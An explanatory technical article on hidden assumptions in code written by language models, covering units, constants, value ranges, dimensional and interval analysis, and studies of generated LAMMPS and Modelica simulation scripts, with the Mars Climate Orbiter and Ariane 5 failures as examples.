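# Unstated assumptions in code written by language models: units, value ranges and physical formulas, and how to find and check them

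## What an unstated assumption in generated code is, and when it is a bug

When someone asks a large language model for a program in one or two sentences of ordinary language, the request rarely specifies everything the program needs, such as the units of the inputs, the values of physical constants, the formula, which inputs the code accepts and how it handles the rest. The model fills in the missing details, usually without mentioning them. Each detail it fills in this way is an *unstated assumption*, which some papers call an implicit or hidden assumption. Most are harmless, but some cause a *silent bug*, a fault that makes a program return wrong results while it runs normally and passes its tests.

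Programmers made unstated assumptions before language models did, but according to *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026), there are now fewer chances to notice them. Traditional development goes from requirements to design to code, and at each step somebody may notice an ambiguity and ask about it. A model goes from the request to running code in one step, so the ambiguity is resolved without anyone discussing it.

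### A function for stopping distance

Take the request "write a function that returns a car's stopping distance from its speed". A typical answer looks like this:

```python
def stopping_distance(v):
    return v**2 / (2 * 0.7 * 9.81)
```

The formula comes from school mechanics. A moving car of mass m has kinetic energy ½mv². Friction stops the car over a distance d by doing work μmgd, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting this work equal to the kinetic energy cancels the mass and gives d = v²/(2μg).

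Those two lines of code settle at least six points that the request does not mention. Speed is in metres per second. The coefficient of friction is 0.7, a common value for a dry road. Gravity is 9.81 m/s². The road is level, the driver brakes instantly, and nobody will ever pass in a negative speed. Changing these choices changes the answer for a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) by very different amounts:

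| Version of the function | Result at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| As written, speed converted to m/s | 56 m |
| g = 9.8 instead of 9.81 | 56 m (6 cm more) |
| Road sloping down at 5 percent | 61 m |
| Wet road, μ = 0.4 | 98 m |
| Dry road, plus 1.5 s reaction time (42 m) | 98 m |
| Wet road, plus 1.5 s reaction time | 140 m |
| The number 100 passed in as if it were m/s | 728 m |

The last row is so far out because the formula squares the speed, so a unit error of a factor of 3.6 puts the result off by a factor of almost 13. Squaring also removes the sign, so a speed of −20 m/s gives the same ordinary-looking 29 m as +20 m/s.

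Suppose the model or the user writes two sensible tests, one checking that a speed of zero gives a distance of zero and the other that a faster car needs a longer distance. Every version in the table passes both, because each multiplies v² by some positive constant, and those with a reaction time add a positive multiple of v. Any such expression is zero at zero speed and increases with speed, so the tests confirm the general shape of the curve but do not check any of the choices in the list.

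A test against a known value would work better, but one value may not be enough. Two functions in the table return 98 m at 100 km/h, one because it assumes a wet road and the other because it includes the driver's reaction time. A test at that speed alone would not distinguish the two functions, but adding one at 50 km/h would, because the first returns 25 m and the second 35 m.

Official figures alone do not settle the matter either. Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives a reaction distance of 42 m and a braking distance of 56 m for an average family car at 100 km/h on a dry road, 98 m in total. On a wet road, the braking distance is 80 m and the total is 122 m. The model's function closely reproduces the dry-road braking distance but falls 42 m short of what Queensland calls the total stopping distance on a dry road.

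The companion page, Queensland Government's *Stopping distances*, unusually lists its assumptions: a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a car that can slow at about 7 m/s², and a sealed, level road. It also gives the coefficient of friction as about 1 on a dry road and about 0.7 on a wet one. A programmer who used 0.7 from that page as the wet-road value in the formula above would get 56 m, which is the distance for a dry road. The page's wet-road figures make sense if the coefficient scales down the 7 m/s², since 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 m/s² gives about 79 m. A code reviewer who only looked up the constant would not notice the error, because 0.7 is correct in the page's own calculation.

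Sources also disagree about reaction time. The road-safety charity Brake asked the Transport Research Laboratory for evidence on British drivers, and its *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances* reports an average of 1.5 seconds. The stopping distances in the official Highway Code are based on 0.67 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 42 m before the brakes come on with the longer reaction time and 19 m with the shorter one.

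### A definition in three parts

Wu, whose tool has a model list its assumptions along with its code, defines them by reference to the request and the code alone. A proposition is an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

1. The request does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but would give meaningfully different code.

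Here, two versions are "meaningfully different" if they behave differently on at least one input that the request does not exclude. In Wu's example, someone requests a login system without specifying how to store passwords. For any password, code that scrambles it with MD5, an old and weak method, stores a different string from code that uses the stronger bcrypt.

The assumption of a dry road in the stopping-distance function meets all three conditions. The request does not mention the road, the code uses 0.7 in its divisor, and a function that used 0.4 instead would answer the same request and return 98 m. The assumptions that speed is in metres per second and that the driver reacts instantly also meet them. So does the assumption that speed is never negative, because a function that raised an error on −20 would also be a reasonable answer.

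Three examples fall outside the definition. The function takes a speed because the request asks for it, so this is not an unstated assumption. The code also doesn't assume that the car weighs 1,500 kg, because the mass cancels and the result is the same whatever the car's mass. Writing `v*v` instead of `v**2` is a choice, but it fails the third condition because it has no consequences.

The third condition, however, is easy to meet. Using 9.81 rather than 9.8 for gravity meets it, although the result changes by only six centimetres. Wu also counts the choice between a fast and a slow algorithm for the same answer, so "behave differently" has to cover running time as well as output. The definition picks out the choices a user might want to know about, but it does not rank them or identify the wrong ones.

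In prose, though not in the formal definition, Wu adds the condition that the model has not reported the choice to the developer. If the model had written "speed in m/s, dry level road, braking distance only" above the function, the code would depend on the same choices, but they would be stated and the developer could object to them.

### Gaps, departures and factual errors

A surprising number in generated code can have three different causes, not all of them unstated assumptions, and they need different checks.

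A *filled gap* is a choice the request left open, such as assuming a dry road. A *departure from the request* contradicts something the request stated. If the user had written "speed in km/h" and the code still treated the number as metres per second, the resulting 728 m would be a departure. A *factual error* is wrong regardless of the request. For example, the formula v²/(μg) omits the factor of 2 and so doubles every distance. The same line of code can fall into different categories depending on the request. Setting μ = 0.7 fills a gap if the request does not mention the road, but departs from the request if it asks for a wet one.

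All three occur in research code. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited SciCode, a widely used set of research-level programming problems from physics, mathematics and neighbouring sciences. They re-derived the expected answers to all 65 test problems and compared what three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) wrote with and without an expert's background notes on each problem.

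Their clearest example of a filled gap concerns a standard way of splitting a matrix into two factors, Q and R. The method works through the columns one by one, and nothing is left to do in the last column. A programmer may stop there or apply the final step anyway, which flips the sign of the last column of Q and of the last diagonal entry of R but leaves their product unchanged. Both conventions are valid, but the problem text did not specify which to use, and only one passed the grading.

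The departure comes from a problem on finite elements, a technique for solving the equations of physics on a mesh. The problem statement explicitly gave a non-standard form of the equations, but without the background notes, all three models silently replaced it with the textbook form. When the notes restated the equations at the point where the models had to implement them, the models used the requested form. The request was complete, so a clarifying question would have been the wrong remedy. In such a case, the user needs to compare the code with the request.

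In a problem on light scattering from layers of electrons, the models made a factual error. They used k, the photon's own momentum, as the momentum it transfers when it bounces straight back. The correct value is 2k, because the photon's momentum reverses from k to −k. Finding this error takes a textbook or someone who knows the physics, since neither the user's wishes nor a closer reading of the request would reveal it.

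Some cases could be classed as either a factual error or a filled gap. A road-safety engineer would probably call the missing reaction time a factual error, since "stopping distance" in that field includes it, but a physics teacher who uses the phrase for braking alone would see no error. When a term in the request has two established meanings, it seems fairest to treat the choice between them as a filled gap.

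### Why only some filled gaps are bugs

You can't tell from the code alone whether the stopping-distance function has a bug, because that depends on what the function is for. If a teacher wants it for a worksheet on kinetic energy, its answer of 56 m is right, and including reaction time would only confuse the class. If a highway engineer wants it for placing a warning sign before a junction in a rainy region, the wet-road and reaction values from the table give 140 m, so the function's answer is 84 m too short.

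Whether an unstated assumption is a bug depends on the *specification*, an explicit statement of what the code must do that is precise enough to check the code against, or, if there is none, on the intent of the person who asked for the code. The assumption is a bug if it conflicts with that specification or intent by enough to matter for the code's intended use. It is a silent bug if there is also no sign that anything is wrong. For example, passing the text "100 km/h" to the function above makes Python stop with an error, but passing the number 100 returns a distance with no error. Wu calls code with silent bugs "working-but-wrong", meaning that it passes its tests but violates what the developer intended.

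Hu and colleagues audited the SciCode benchmark and classified 262 defects. The largest group, 77 of them, were conventions that the reference answer assumed but the problem text did not specify. A model that chose another convention failed despite giving a legitimate answer. After the corrections, twelve leading models of mid-2026 went from solving 45–60% of the subproblems to 84–98%. That rise reflects all the repairs, including those to wrong reference answers and overly tight tolerances, so it does not measure the effect of the missing conventions alone. But it is a good reason, when a study reports that a model's code is "wrong", to ask first whether the request determined the right answer.

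The reference solution can also be wrong. In an image-filtering problem, the text asked for a strict boundary, but the reference solution used an inclusive one. The audit also dropped a problem on focusing a laser beam because its text did not determine a unique answer and no method could reproduce the expected one, so there was no way to decide whether code written for it had a bug. The authors did all the reviewing themselves, so there is some room for dispute about individual cases, though the sign convention in the matrix example is clear enough.

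Systems engineers had reached a similar view before code generation became routine. In *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023) described a hidden assumption as a property that would belong in a requirements document and affects how people build, test or use a system, but that nobody follows up fully because the people it affects are unaware of it. Unlike Wu's definition, which depends on the request and the code, this one depends on what people know. It allows for an assumption that is documented where customers never see it, and for one that is undocumented but that everybody would describe correctly if asked.

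Harel and colleagues also point out that hidden assumptions often make systems simpler and cheaper. A low-cost gadget that fails in bright sunlight is a reasonable product, and stating every such limit takes time. They find assumptions in almost every line of code. Even a constant involves two, its value and the less obvious assumption that this value is fixed and holds everywhere the code uses it. Using 0.7 in the stopping-distance function therefore assumes dry asphalt, and also that tyres, road and speed make no difference.

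They tried a simple way to draw out assumptions from GPT-4, which later models have long since surpassed. They asked it for the equations of a pendulum and then for the assumptions behind them. It listed thirteen, including a small swing, no friction and a rigid rod, but left out that the pivot stays fixed in space and that the pendulum swings in a plane. When asked about those two directly, it answered correctly and confirmed that they belonged on the list. One informal trial is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a model can omit an assumption from a list even when it can answer correctly about it, so a long list may still be incomplete.

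### Dimensional analysis

Some mistakes can be found without knowing what the user wanted. *Dimensional analysis* checks that a formula combines its quantities in a physically possible way. A dimension is the kind of thing a quantity is, such as length or time, and a unit is a scale for measuring it, such as the metre or the foot. *Automated Dimensional Analysis for PDEs* (Habera and Zilian, 2026) describes each quantity by a list of exponents, one for each of the seven base dimensions of the International System of Units. Speed has 1 for length and −1 for time. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, dividing subtracts them, and raising to a power multiplies them. Only quantities with identical exponents can be added or compared. In the stopping-distance formula, v² has exponents of 2 for length and −2 for time, g has 1 for length and −2 for time, and μ is a pure number. The quotient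 therefore has 1 for length and 0 for time, so it is a distance, as it should be. If the model had forgotten the square, the result would have been a time, and the check would have failed.

The dimensional check misses some errors. The formula passes without its factor of 2, because 2 has no dimension, and it passes with any value of μ for the same reason. A speed in kilometres per hour also passes where metres per second are needed, since both units have the same dimension. To catch that error, the program must store the unit with the number, as libraries such as Pint do in Python, because a bare 100 could be in either unit.

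*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of physics simulations written with language models, describes two errors, only one of which a dimensional check would catch. In one run, a Claude model treated the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012 kg/mol, which made a reaction calculation wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Both values have the same unit, so the error can only be found by checking the magnitude. In another error from the same stage, the density formula used the reciprocal of the molar mass. This changes the exponents of the units, so a dimensional check catches it.

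A well-known unit error led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite, in September 1999. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a data file in which ground software recorded the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds. The navigators read the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so they underestimated the impulse of each thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. Over nine months the errors put the craft about 170 km lower than planned when it reached Mars. Later estimates put its closest approach at an altitude of 57 km, below the 80 km minimum it could survive. The software never crashed, and although navigators noticed discrepancies during the spring and summer, they reported them only informally.

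Harel and colleagues list this accident among the failures due to hidden assumptions, and the navigators did assume metric data. But the software that wrote the file departed from the request, because the interface documents required metric units. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) blames a verification process that never confirmed that the software met its requirements. Checking the code against the specification would have been enough to find the error. Dimensional analysis in the narrow sense would not have caught it, because pound-seconds and newton-seconds have the same dimension.

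### Interval analysis

*Interval analysis* computes the range of values a program can produce from the range of each input. It replaces every number with a pair of bounds and calculates with those. To add two ranges, it adds their lower bounds and their upper bounds. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. For speeds from 0 to 50 m/s and friction from 0.4 to 0.7, the stopping-distance function yields distances from 0 to 319 m, which is plausible. If callers pass speeds in km/h, the input range becomes 0 to 180 and the upper bound rises to more than 4 km, which is farther than any car needs to stop. If the friction range includes zero, the function can divide by zero and the distance has no upper bound. No real result falls outside the computed bounds, but they can be too wide, so a reviewer has to expect some false alarms. For example,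 computing `v*v` for speeds between −20 and 30 as a product of two independent ranges gives a minimum of −600, though no square is negative. The method also misses a wrong constant that yields plausible values, such as a dry-road μ used for a wet road.

The ranges fed into the analysis are themselves assumptions, and the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket failed because one such assumption was wrong. On 4 June 1996 the launcher veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), software in the navigation unit tried to convert a 64-bit number that depended on horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, where the number could not get that large, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

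The engineers had identified seven variables at risk in such conversions. They protected four and deliberately left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80 percent. They reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a wide margin of safety, which was true for Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The code that destroyed the rocket therefore met its specification, unlike the Mars software, which had violated an adequate one.

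The conversion raised an error instead of failing silently, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The board's recommendations included identifying "all implicit assumptions made by the code" about the values it receives, verifying the range of every variable, and putting trajectory data into the specification. The trajectory data matters because an interval analysis using Ariane 4's speeds would have classified the conversion as safe.

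## Molecular dynamics scripts: wrong units and default values

A molecular dynamics program simulates a material atom by atom. It calculates the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours, advances every atom by a very short time step, often a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ s), and repeats this thousands or millions of times. LAMMPS, one of the most widely used such programs, takes its instructions from a text file called an input script. One command in the script selects a system of units, and LAMMPS reads the numbers that follow in those units. The numbers are written without units, so a wrong value is hard to spot.

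Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, tested whether language models can write these scripts from a paragraph like those in the methods section of a research paper. The Purdue University team used three requests:

- Hold a small aluminium crystal at 300 K and atmospheric pressure for 500 picoseconds (ps, 10⁻¹² s).
- Melt a nickel crystal by heating it from 300 K to 2,500 K at 10 K per picosecond.
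- Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 km/s to study spall, the internal fracture that follows when shock waves pull a material apart.

Each of eight models wrote ten scripts per request, 240 in all. Five came out in 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5) and three in the spring of 2026 (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7). More capable models have since replaced all eight.

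Every request came with instructions to assume no values beyond the description and to output only the script, without comments. The models could not follow the first instruction, because a script that builds a crystal needs a lattice constant (the side length of the repeating cube of atoms) and none of the three requests gives one. They had to assume a value, and the ban on comments kept them from reporting it. The study therefore shows which assumptions models make when they cannot mention them, but not how often they would flag those assumptions if allowed to.

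### Four stages of checking

The first stage standardizes each script by removing comments, replacing variables with their values and writing out loops in full. A parser then checks every command against the grammar of the LAMMPS language. The pipeline runs the scripts that pass in LAMMPS, cutting each simulation to ten steps to save computing time. If LAMMPS stops with an error, the pipeline replaces the script's description of the forces between atoms with a dummy that has no forces and tries again, to check whether that description was the only problem.

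The last stage is a checklist of physical conditions with a tolerance for each value. It includes the lattice constant, the size and boundaries of the simulation box, temperature, pressure, timestep, heating rate and starting velocities.

| Scripts | Passed the parser | Ran unchanged | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models from 2024–25 (150 scripts) | 111 (74%) | 48 (32%) | 41 (27%) |
| Three models from 2026 (90 scripts) | 82 (91%) | 50 (56%) | 41 (46%) |
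| Aluminium, all models (80 scripts) | 76 | 61 | 58 |
| Nickel, all models (80 scripts) | 69 | 26 | 23 |
| Niobium, all models (80 scripts) | 48 | 11 | 1 |

The accuracy figures for the two groups of models come from different methods. Experts checked the 150 older scripts by hand, while a program applied the criteria to the 90 newer ones. Holbrook and colleagues warn that automatic scoring is unreliable here because there are so many ways to write a script correctly or incorrectly. Some of the rise in accuracy from 27 to 46 percent could therefore come from the change of method. The gains in parsing and running are more reliable because the same software measured them for both groups.

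GPT-5 wrote the only correct niobium script, and an expert confirmed that it was correct. The 2026 models scored zero out of 30 on the same request, but that score was automatic.

The last two columns show that a clean run was good evidence of a correct script for the easy requests, aluminium and nickel, but not for the hard one, niobium. Of the scripts that ran unchanged, 58 out of 61 were correct for aluminium, 23 out of 26 for nickel and one out of 11 for niobium. The other ten niobium scripts ran their few steps without errors but failed at least one physical condition.

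### A speed 100 times too high

The niobium request gives the impact speed as 2 km/s. The scripts used LAMMPS's "metal" units, which the manual page *units command* defines as ångströms (10⁻¹⁰ m) for distance, picoseconds (10⁻¹² s) for time and ångströms per picosecond for velocity. One ångström per picosecond is 100 m/s, so the scripts should give the speed as 20.

Holbrook and colleagues often found 2000 instead. That number would be right in a script that used SI units, but in metal units it sets a speed of 200 km/s:

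| LAMMPS unit system | Unit of velocity | Right number for 2 km/s | Speed set by the number 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| si | m/s | 2000 | 2 km/s |
| metal | Å/ps | 20 | 200 km/s |
| real | Å/fs | 0.02 | 200,000 km/s |

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a projectile 100 times too fast carries 10,000 times too much energy. At 2 km/s, each niobium atom has about 1.9 electronvolts (eV) of kinetic energy from the projectile's motion, well below the roughly 7.6 eV needed to pull an atom out of the solid. At 200 km/s, it has about 19,000 eV. Nothing solid would survive that collision, so the simulation would no longer show how the metal cracks.

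LAMMPS accepts the command because it is valid, but an error this large may become apparent when the simulation runs. With a timestep of one femtosecond, each projectile atom would move 2 Å per step, most of the 2.9 Å between neighbouring atoms. The numerical method breaks down at that point, and LAMMPS may abort. *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on molecular simulations, has a category for unit and dimension errors, but a classifier assigns errors to it from LAMMPS's error messages, so the category would not include a script that set the wrong speed and kept running.

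Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly assumed SI units. Converting the script's number back to km/s is enough to show that it doesn't match the request.

The other lengths in the niobium request can lead to the same kind of mistake. The request gives the sizes of the two blocks in unit cells and the gap between them in nanometres, but metal units use ångströms. The 1.5 nm gap is 15 Å, or about 4.5 unit cells. Miscalculated gaps and block sizes were among the most common errors on that request.

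### Placeholders instead of physical constants

The request for aluminium specifies a crystal five unit cells wide in each direction but does not give the size of the cell. A materials scientist would look up the lattice constant, about 4.05 Å. In many scripts across the study, models wrote 1 Å instead.

Shrinking the edge of aluminium's unit cell from 4.05 Å to 1 Å divides the cell's volume by 66, which raises the density from 2.7 to about 180 g/cm³, higher than at the centre of the Sun. The request didn't specify a value, so the model filled one in, but no reading of the request makes 1 Å acceptable.

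The number 1 may come from LAMMPS's own conventions, though Holbrook and colleagues do not trace its source. According to the LAMMPS manual, a script that defines no lattice gets a default spacing of one distance unit, which is 1 Å in metal units. Other commands can measure distances with this default, but LAMMPS stops with an error if a script tries to create atoms from it. If a model writes 1 Å into the definition of a real crystal, the script has a wrong lattice constant and no longer triggers the error that would have exposed the missing value.

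Some scripts had a similar error in the damping constants, which set how quickly the thermostat and barostat pull temperature and pressure towards their targets. The values were off by orders of magnitude. A plausible cause is copying a value from a script in LAMMPS's "real" units, which measure time in femtoseconds. A thermostat setting of 100 is ordinary in those units, where it means 0.1 ps, but in a metal-units script it means 100 ps. That is almost half of the 220 ps that the nickel simulation needs to heat from 300 K to 2,500 K, so the thermostat would react too slowly to keep the temperature close to its target.

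The aluminium request states both damping constants (0.1 ps for temperature and 1 ps for pressure), but the nickel request states neither. A wrong damping constant in an aluminium script therefore contradicts the request, while in a nickel script the model has chosen the value itself, and a reviewer can only find the error by knowing what values are reasonable.

A language's defaults can also change the physics when a script omits an option. The niobium script has to add the impact velocity to the atoms' thermal motion, which in LAMMPS takes a velocity command ending in `sum yes`. Without those two words the command still runs, but the new velocity replaces the old one, so the atoms lose their thermal motion in the direction of impact. Some models instead wrote `velocity ... add`, which does not exist. This mistake is much less dangerous because LAMMPS rejects the command.

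### Is the wrong potential keyword a bug?

The most common failure in the study was an incorrectly specified interatomic potential, the formula and data LAMMPS uses to calculate the forces between atoms. Nearly a third of the 150 older scripts had this error, as did a smaller share of the newer ones.

Each request named the potential by its developers and its source, an online collection called OpenKIM. All three potentials belong to a family for metals, the embedded atom method (EAM). The requests did not specify which of LAMMPS's EAM keywords to use. The main ones are `eam`, `eam/alloy` and `eam/fs`, and each expects a data file with a different layout. Holbrook and colleagues treat the choice as something a specialist would know without being told.

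Only the keyword that matches the file will work, so the models were not free to choose another, but a wrong keyword does not always seem to be the model's error. For aluminium, the citation in the request included the words "EAM alloy potential", and the instructions told the models to infer the keyword from such clues, so a model that wrote plain `eam` had overlooked one. The niobium citation contains no such clue, and the file had the uninformative name `prompt1.potential`, so a model that could not open the file had to guess. The best remedy in that case is to give the model the file, or at least its first few lines.

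Either way, a mismatch normally stops LAMMPS as soon as it tries to read the file, so the bug is not silent. The study's tables also show how much the keyword affects the scores, because they list separately the scripts that met every other condition once the dummy potential was in place. Ignoring keyword errors raises the older models from 41 to 59 correct scripts out of 150 (39 percent) and the newer ones from 41 to 46 out of 90 (51 percent). The gap between the generations shrinks from 18 to 12 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 gains the most, going from 9 correct scripts to 17 out of 30. On the niobium request, the score stays at 1 out of 80.

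The boundaries in the niobium simulation are a better example of a real choice. The request specifies free boundaries along the direction of impact, and either of the two kinds LAMMPS offers would satisfy it: a fixed wall or a "shrink-wrapped" one that moves with the atoms. However, a fixed wall is only safe if the script makes the box long enough to hold the fragments that fly off after the collision.

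### A validation tool for agents

Holbrook and colleagues packaged the first three stages of their pipeline as a tool that an AI agent can call while it writes a script. The tool reports faulty lines, tries a ten-step run and comes with a guide to common mistakes. They gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and each model wrote one script for each of three requests. An expert reviewed all six scripts by hand and judged five fully correct. Opus 4.7 succeeded on all three requests, including the niobium one.

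The tool may account for little of the apparent large improvement over 1 out of 80. The agents' first drafts already passed most of the automatic stages, so the tool had little to repair. Working as agents, the models also used roughly ten times as many tokens as in the main experiment. They had a folder of potential files where they could have looked up the format, and their prompt did not forbid comments. There were only six scripts, and no agent worked without the tool for comparison.

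For the aluminium simulation at 300 K, Opus 4.7 started the atoms at 600 K, although the request gives no starting temperature. The experts accepted this choice, which might look like an error. It is sensible because atoms placed exactly on their lattice sites have no vibrational potential energy at first. About half of their kinetic energy soon turns into potential energy, which brings the temperature down towards 300 K.

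The one failure was Sonnet 4.6's niobium script, which passed every automatic stage. It multiplied the box dimensions by the lattice constant once too often, making the system 3.3 times too large in each direction. Niobium's lattice constant is 3.3 Å, so the likely cause is a confusion of units. In *Regions command*, a thread on a LAMMPS user forum, an experienced user explains to Arun that LAMMPS by default reads a region's dimensions as multiples of the lattice spacing, not as absolute lengths. Twenty unit cells of niobium measure 66 Å. If a script passes the number 66 to a command that expects a number of cells, the block becomes 66 cells wide instead of 20.

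A ten-step simulation runs just as well in a box of the wrong size. Holbrook and colleagues note that a person could find the error by looking at a picture of the system or its thermodynamic output. An even simpler check would be to compare the number of atoms LAMMPS prints when it creates them with the number expected. A unit cell of niobium's crystal type contains two atoms, so the projectile should have 20 × 20 × 20 × 2 = 16,000 atoms and the target, which is twice as long, should have 32,000. Making everything 3.3 times larger in all three directions multiplies the total by about 36, from 48,000 to about 1.7 million.

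### Unit errors in reactor models

*Text2Model* (Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed count of unit errors, though from weaker models. The researchers tested GPT-4o, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of Llama that they had trained further on similar examples. They asked each model to write simulations of chemical reactors in Modelica, a language in which the programmer states the equations and the software solves them. They varied the units in the requests, so a value might be given in calories when the simulation needed joules. They counted eight kinds of error by hand in the answers to 26 requests.

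| Kind of error | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama with extra training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conversion of a given value to SI units | 112 | 41 | 50 |
| Units that conflict within an equation | 14 | 0 | 63 |
| Wrong or invented parameter value | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Incorrect equation | 112 | 39 | 42 |
| Faulty declaration of a parameter or variable | 89 | 0 | 27 |
| Undefined variable | 4 | 29 | 0 |
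| Equations that cannot determine all the unknowns | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Other syntax errors | 56 | 15 | 4 |

The last four kinds of error usually stop the program from compiling or solving, but the first four can all go undetected and produce plausible numbers. A user would have to find these without help from the software. They make up 61 percent of the original Llama's errors and 83 percent of GPT-4o's, though GPT-4o made fewer than half as many errors in total.

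GPT-4o often wrote its conversion factors into the code, where a reader could check them, but applied them inconsistently, which is why it has so many unit conflicts within equations. The software Dymola can detect such conflicts in Modelica code if the programmer declares variables with specific types, such as `Concentration` or `Density`. Most of the answers from GPT-4o and the original Llama declared every variable as a plain `Real` number, which bypasses the check. The extra training taught Llama to use the specific types, and its unit conflicts fell to zero.

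In a separate test, Rupprecht and colleagues left necessary parameter values out of a request. Both versions of Llama made up numbers. GPT-4o made up one value and left another undefined. Leaving a value undefined is better than making one up, because the program then cannot run until someone supplies it.

### What unit-aware types can catch

A type system is a set of rules a compiler uses to check, before a program runs, that each value is of a suitable kind. Some type systems treat physical quantities as separate kinds. A check on dimensions alone would catch a formula that adds a force to a momentum, and would have caught the dimensionally wrong radiation coefficient in the cosmology program discussed later. But it would accept km/s in place of Å/ps, just as it accepts km/h in place of m/s.

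Stricter systems also track the unit. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) treats adding metres to feet as an error, even though both are lengths. The programmer has to request a conversion, and the system supplies the factor from its declared units. Such a system would reject the niobium projectile's speed in km/s where a command needs Å/ps, and the conversion would give 20 Å/ps.

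F#, a general-purpose language with built-in units, lets programmers write conversion factors themselves. It checks that a factor is labelled as feet per metre, but not that the number is 3.28084. Allen cites a case from a widely used weather model, in which code converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. F#'s rules would accept either number. Allen's system can detect contradictions between declared units. If a yard is 3 feet and a foot is 0.3048 metres, a yard must be 0.9144 metres, so the checker rejects a declaration that it is 0.9. It would still accept a wrong factor that contradicts no other declaration.

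*CORSIKA 8* (Alameddine, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes software that simulates the particle showers set off by cosmic rays. The software's C++ types record the dimensions of each quantity, and a mismatch prevents the code from compiling. The types do not record units. When a programmer writes `1.450_km`, the compiler immediately converts the value to a common base unit, so kilometres and metres can be confused only where someone types the wrong suffix.

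An ordinary dimension check would also reject some legitimate formulas. Particle physicists, for example, often set the speed of light to 1 and write E² = p² + m², which treats energy, momentum and mass as having the same dimension. Alameddine and colleagues added an eighth dimension to the usual seven, reserved for energies, masses and momenta in these units, with explicit functions for converting back.

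All of this protection ends where a quantity leaves the program as a bare number. Pint, the Python library mentioned earlier, can convert the projectile's speed correctly, but a LAMMPS script is plain text:

```python
speed = 2 * ureg.km / ureg.s
vz = speed.to("angstrom/ps").magnitude      # 20
line = f"velocity projectile set 0 0 {vz} sum yes"
```

The second line strips off the unit, because LAMMPS has no place for it. If someone later switches the script from metal to real units, the same 20 becomes 20 Å/fs, or 2,000 km/s, and neither Pint nor LAMMPS will report an error. The thruster data for Mars Climate Orbiter also passed between two programs as numbers without units attached. In *Decidable By Construction*, Haynes (2026) proposes a compiler that would attach a declared contract to every such boundary, so that a value must have the same meaning on both sides. The design is for new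 systems, and a text format like LAMMPS's would need a wrapper that writes the unit command and the numbers together.

Types would also have missed the 1 Å lattice constant, since it is a length in the right unit. But an interface that distinguished lengths from dimensionless numbers would have prevented the oversized niobium box by rejecting 66 Å as a number of cells.

### Can models label the quantities correctly?

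A unit or dimension check depends on labels that state what each variable measures. If the model that writes the code also writes the labels, it can make the same mistake in both, and the check will pass.

Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, measured how often models get the labels right. They gave three small models descriptions of ten physics problems, from pipe flow to laser welding of metal powder. Each model had to identify the relevant quantities and write down the dimensions of each as exponents of mass, length, time and so on. Half of the trials used a reworded description that explained one quantity without naming it. GPT-5 mini then compared the answers with entries retrieved from a collection of 247 physical quantities, and the original model could revise its answer once. Each model went through 200 trials:

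| Model | Correct at the first attempt | Correct after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

The score is strict, because one wrong exponent fails the whole trial. Some errors were crude, such as when GPT-4o mini gave a temperature difference the dimension of time. Others were mistakes a physicist might make. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini both mishandled the integral of squared velocity over distance from a wall, for example by leaving out the power of length that the integration adds. GPT-5 mini took η to mean magnetic diffusivity when it stood for electrical resistivity. η is an established symbol for both quantities, which have different dimensions, and the retrieved definition helped the model correct the error.

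The large gains after revision suggest that an independent source of definitions is useful, especially for weaker models. But the trials did not include a second attempt without the retrieved entries, so some of the improvement may come from trying again. The checking step also caused failures. In a problem about rough surfaces, every model assigned all the dimensions correctly on the first attempt, but six trials failed because the checker's corrections or the records it cited did not pass the system's consistency tests.

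## Control programs: checking the value ranges that code takes for granted

A control program reads sensors and sets motors, valves or heaters. Many of its unstated assumptions concern the range of a number, as they did in the navigation software of Ariane 5. A function that converts a sensor reading to volts is a small example:

```python
def volts(raw):
    return raw / 1023 * 3.3
```

The sensor produces a voltage, and a converter turns it into a whole number. The function assumes a 10-bit converter, which outputs 0 to 1023, with 1023 standing for 3.3 V. Suppose the request did not mention the converter and the device has a 12-bit one, which outputs 0 to 4095. At half scale the converter outputs 2048, and the function returns 6.6 V, four times the true 1.65 V.

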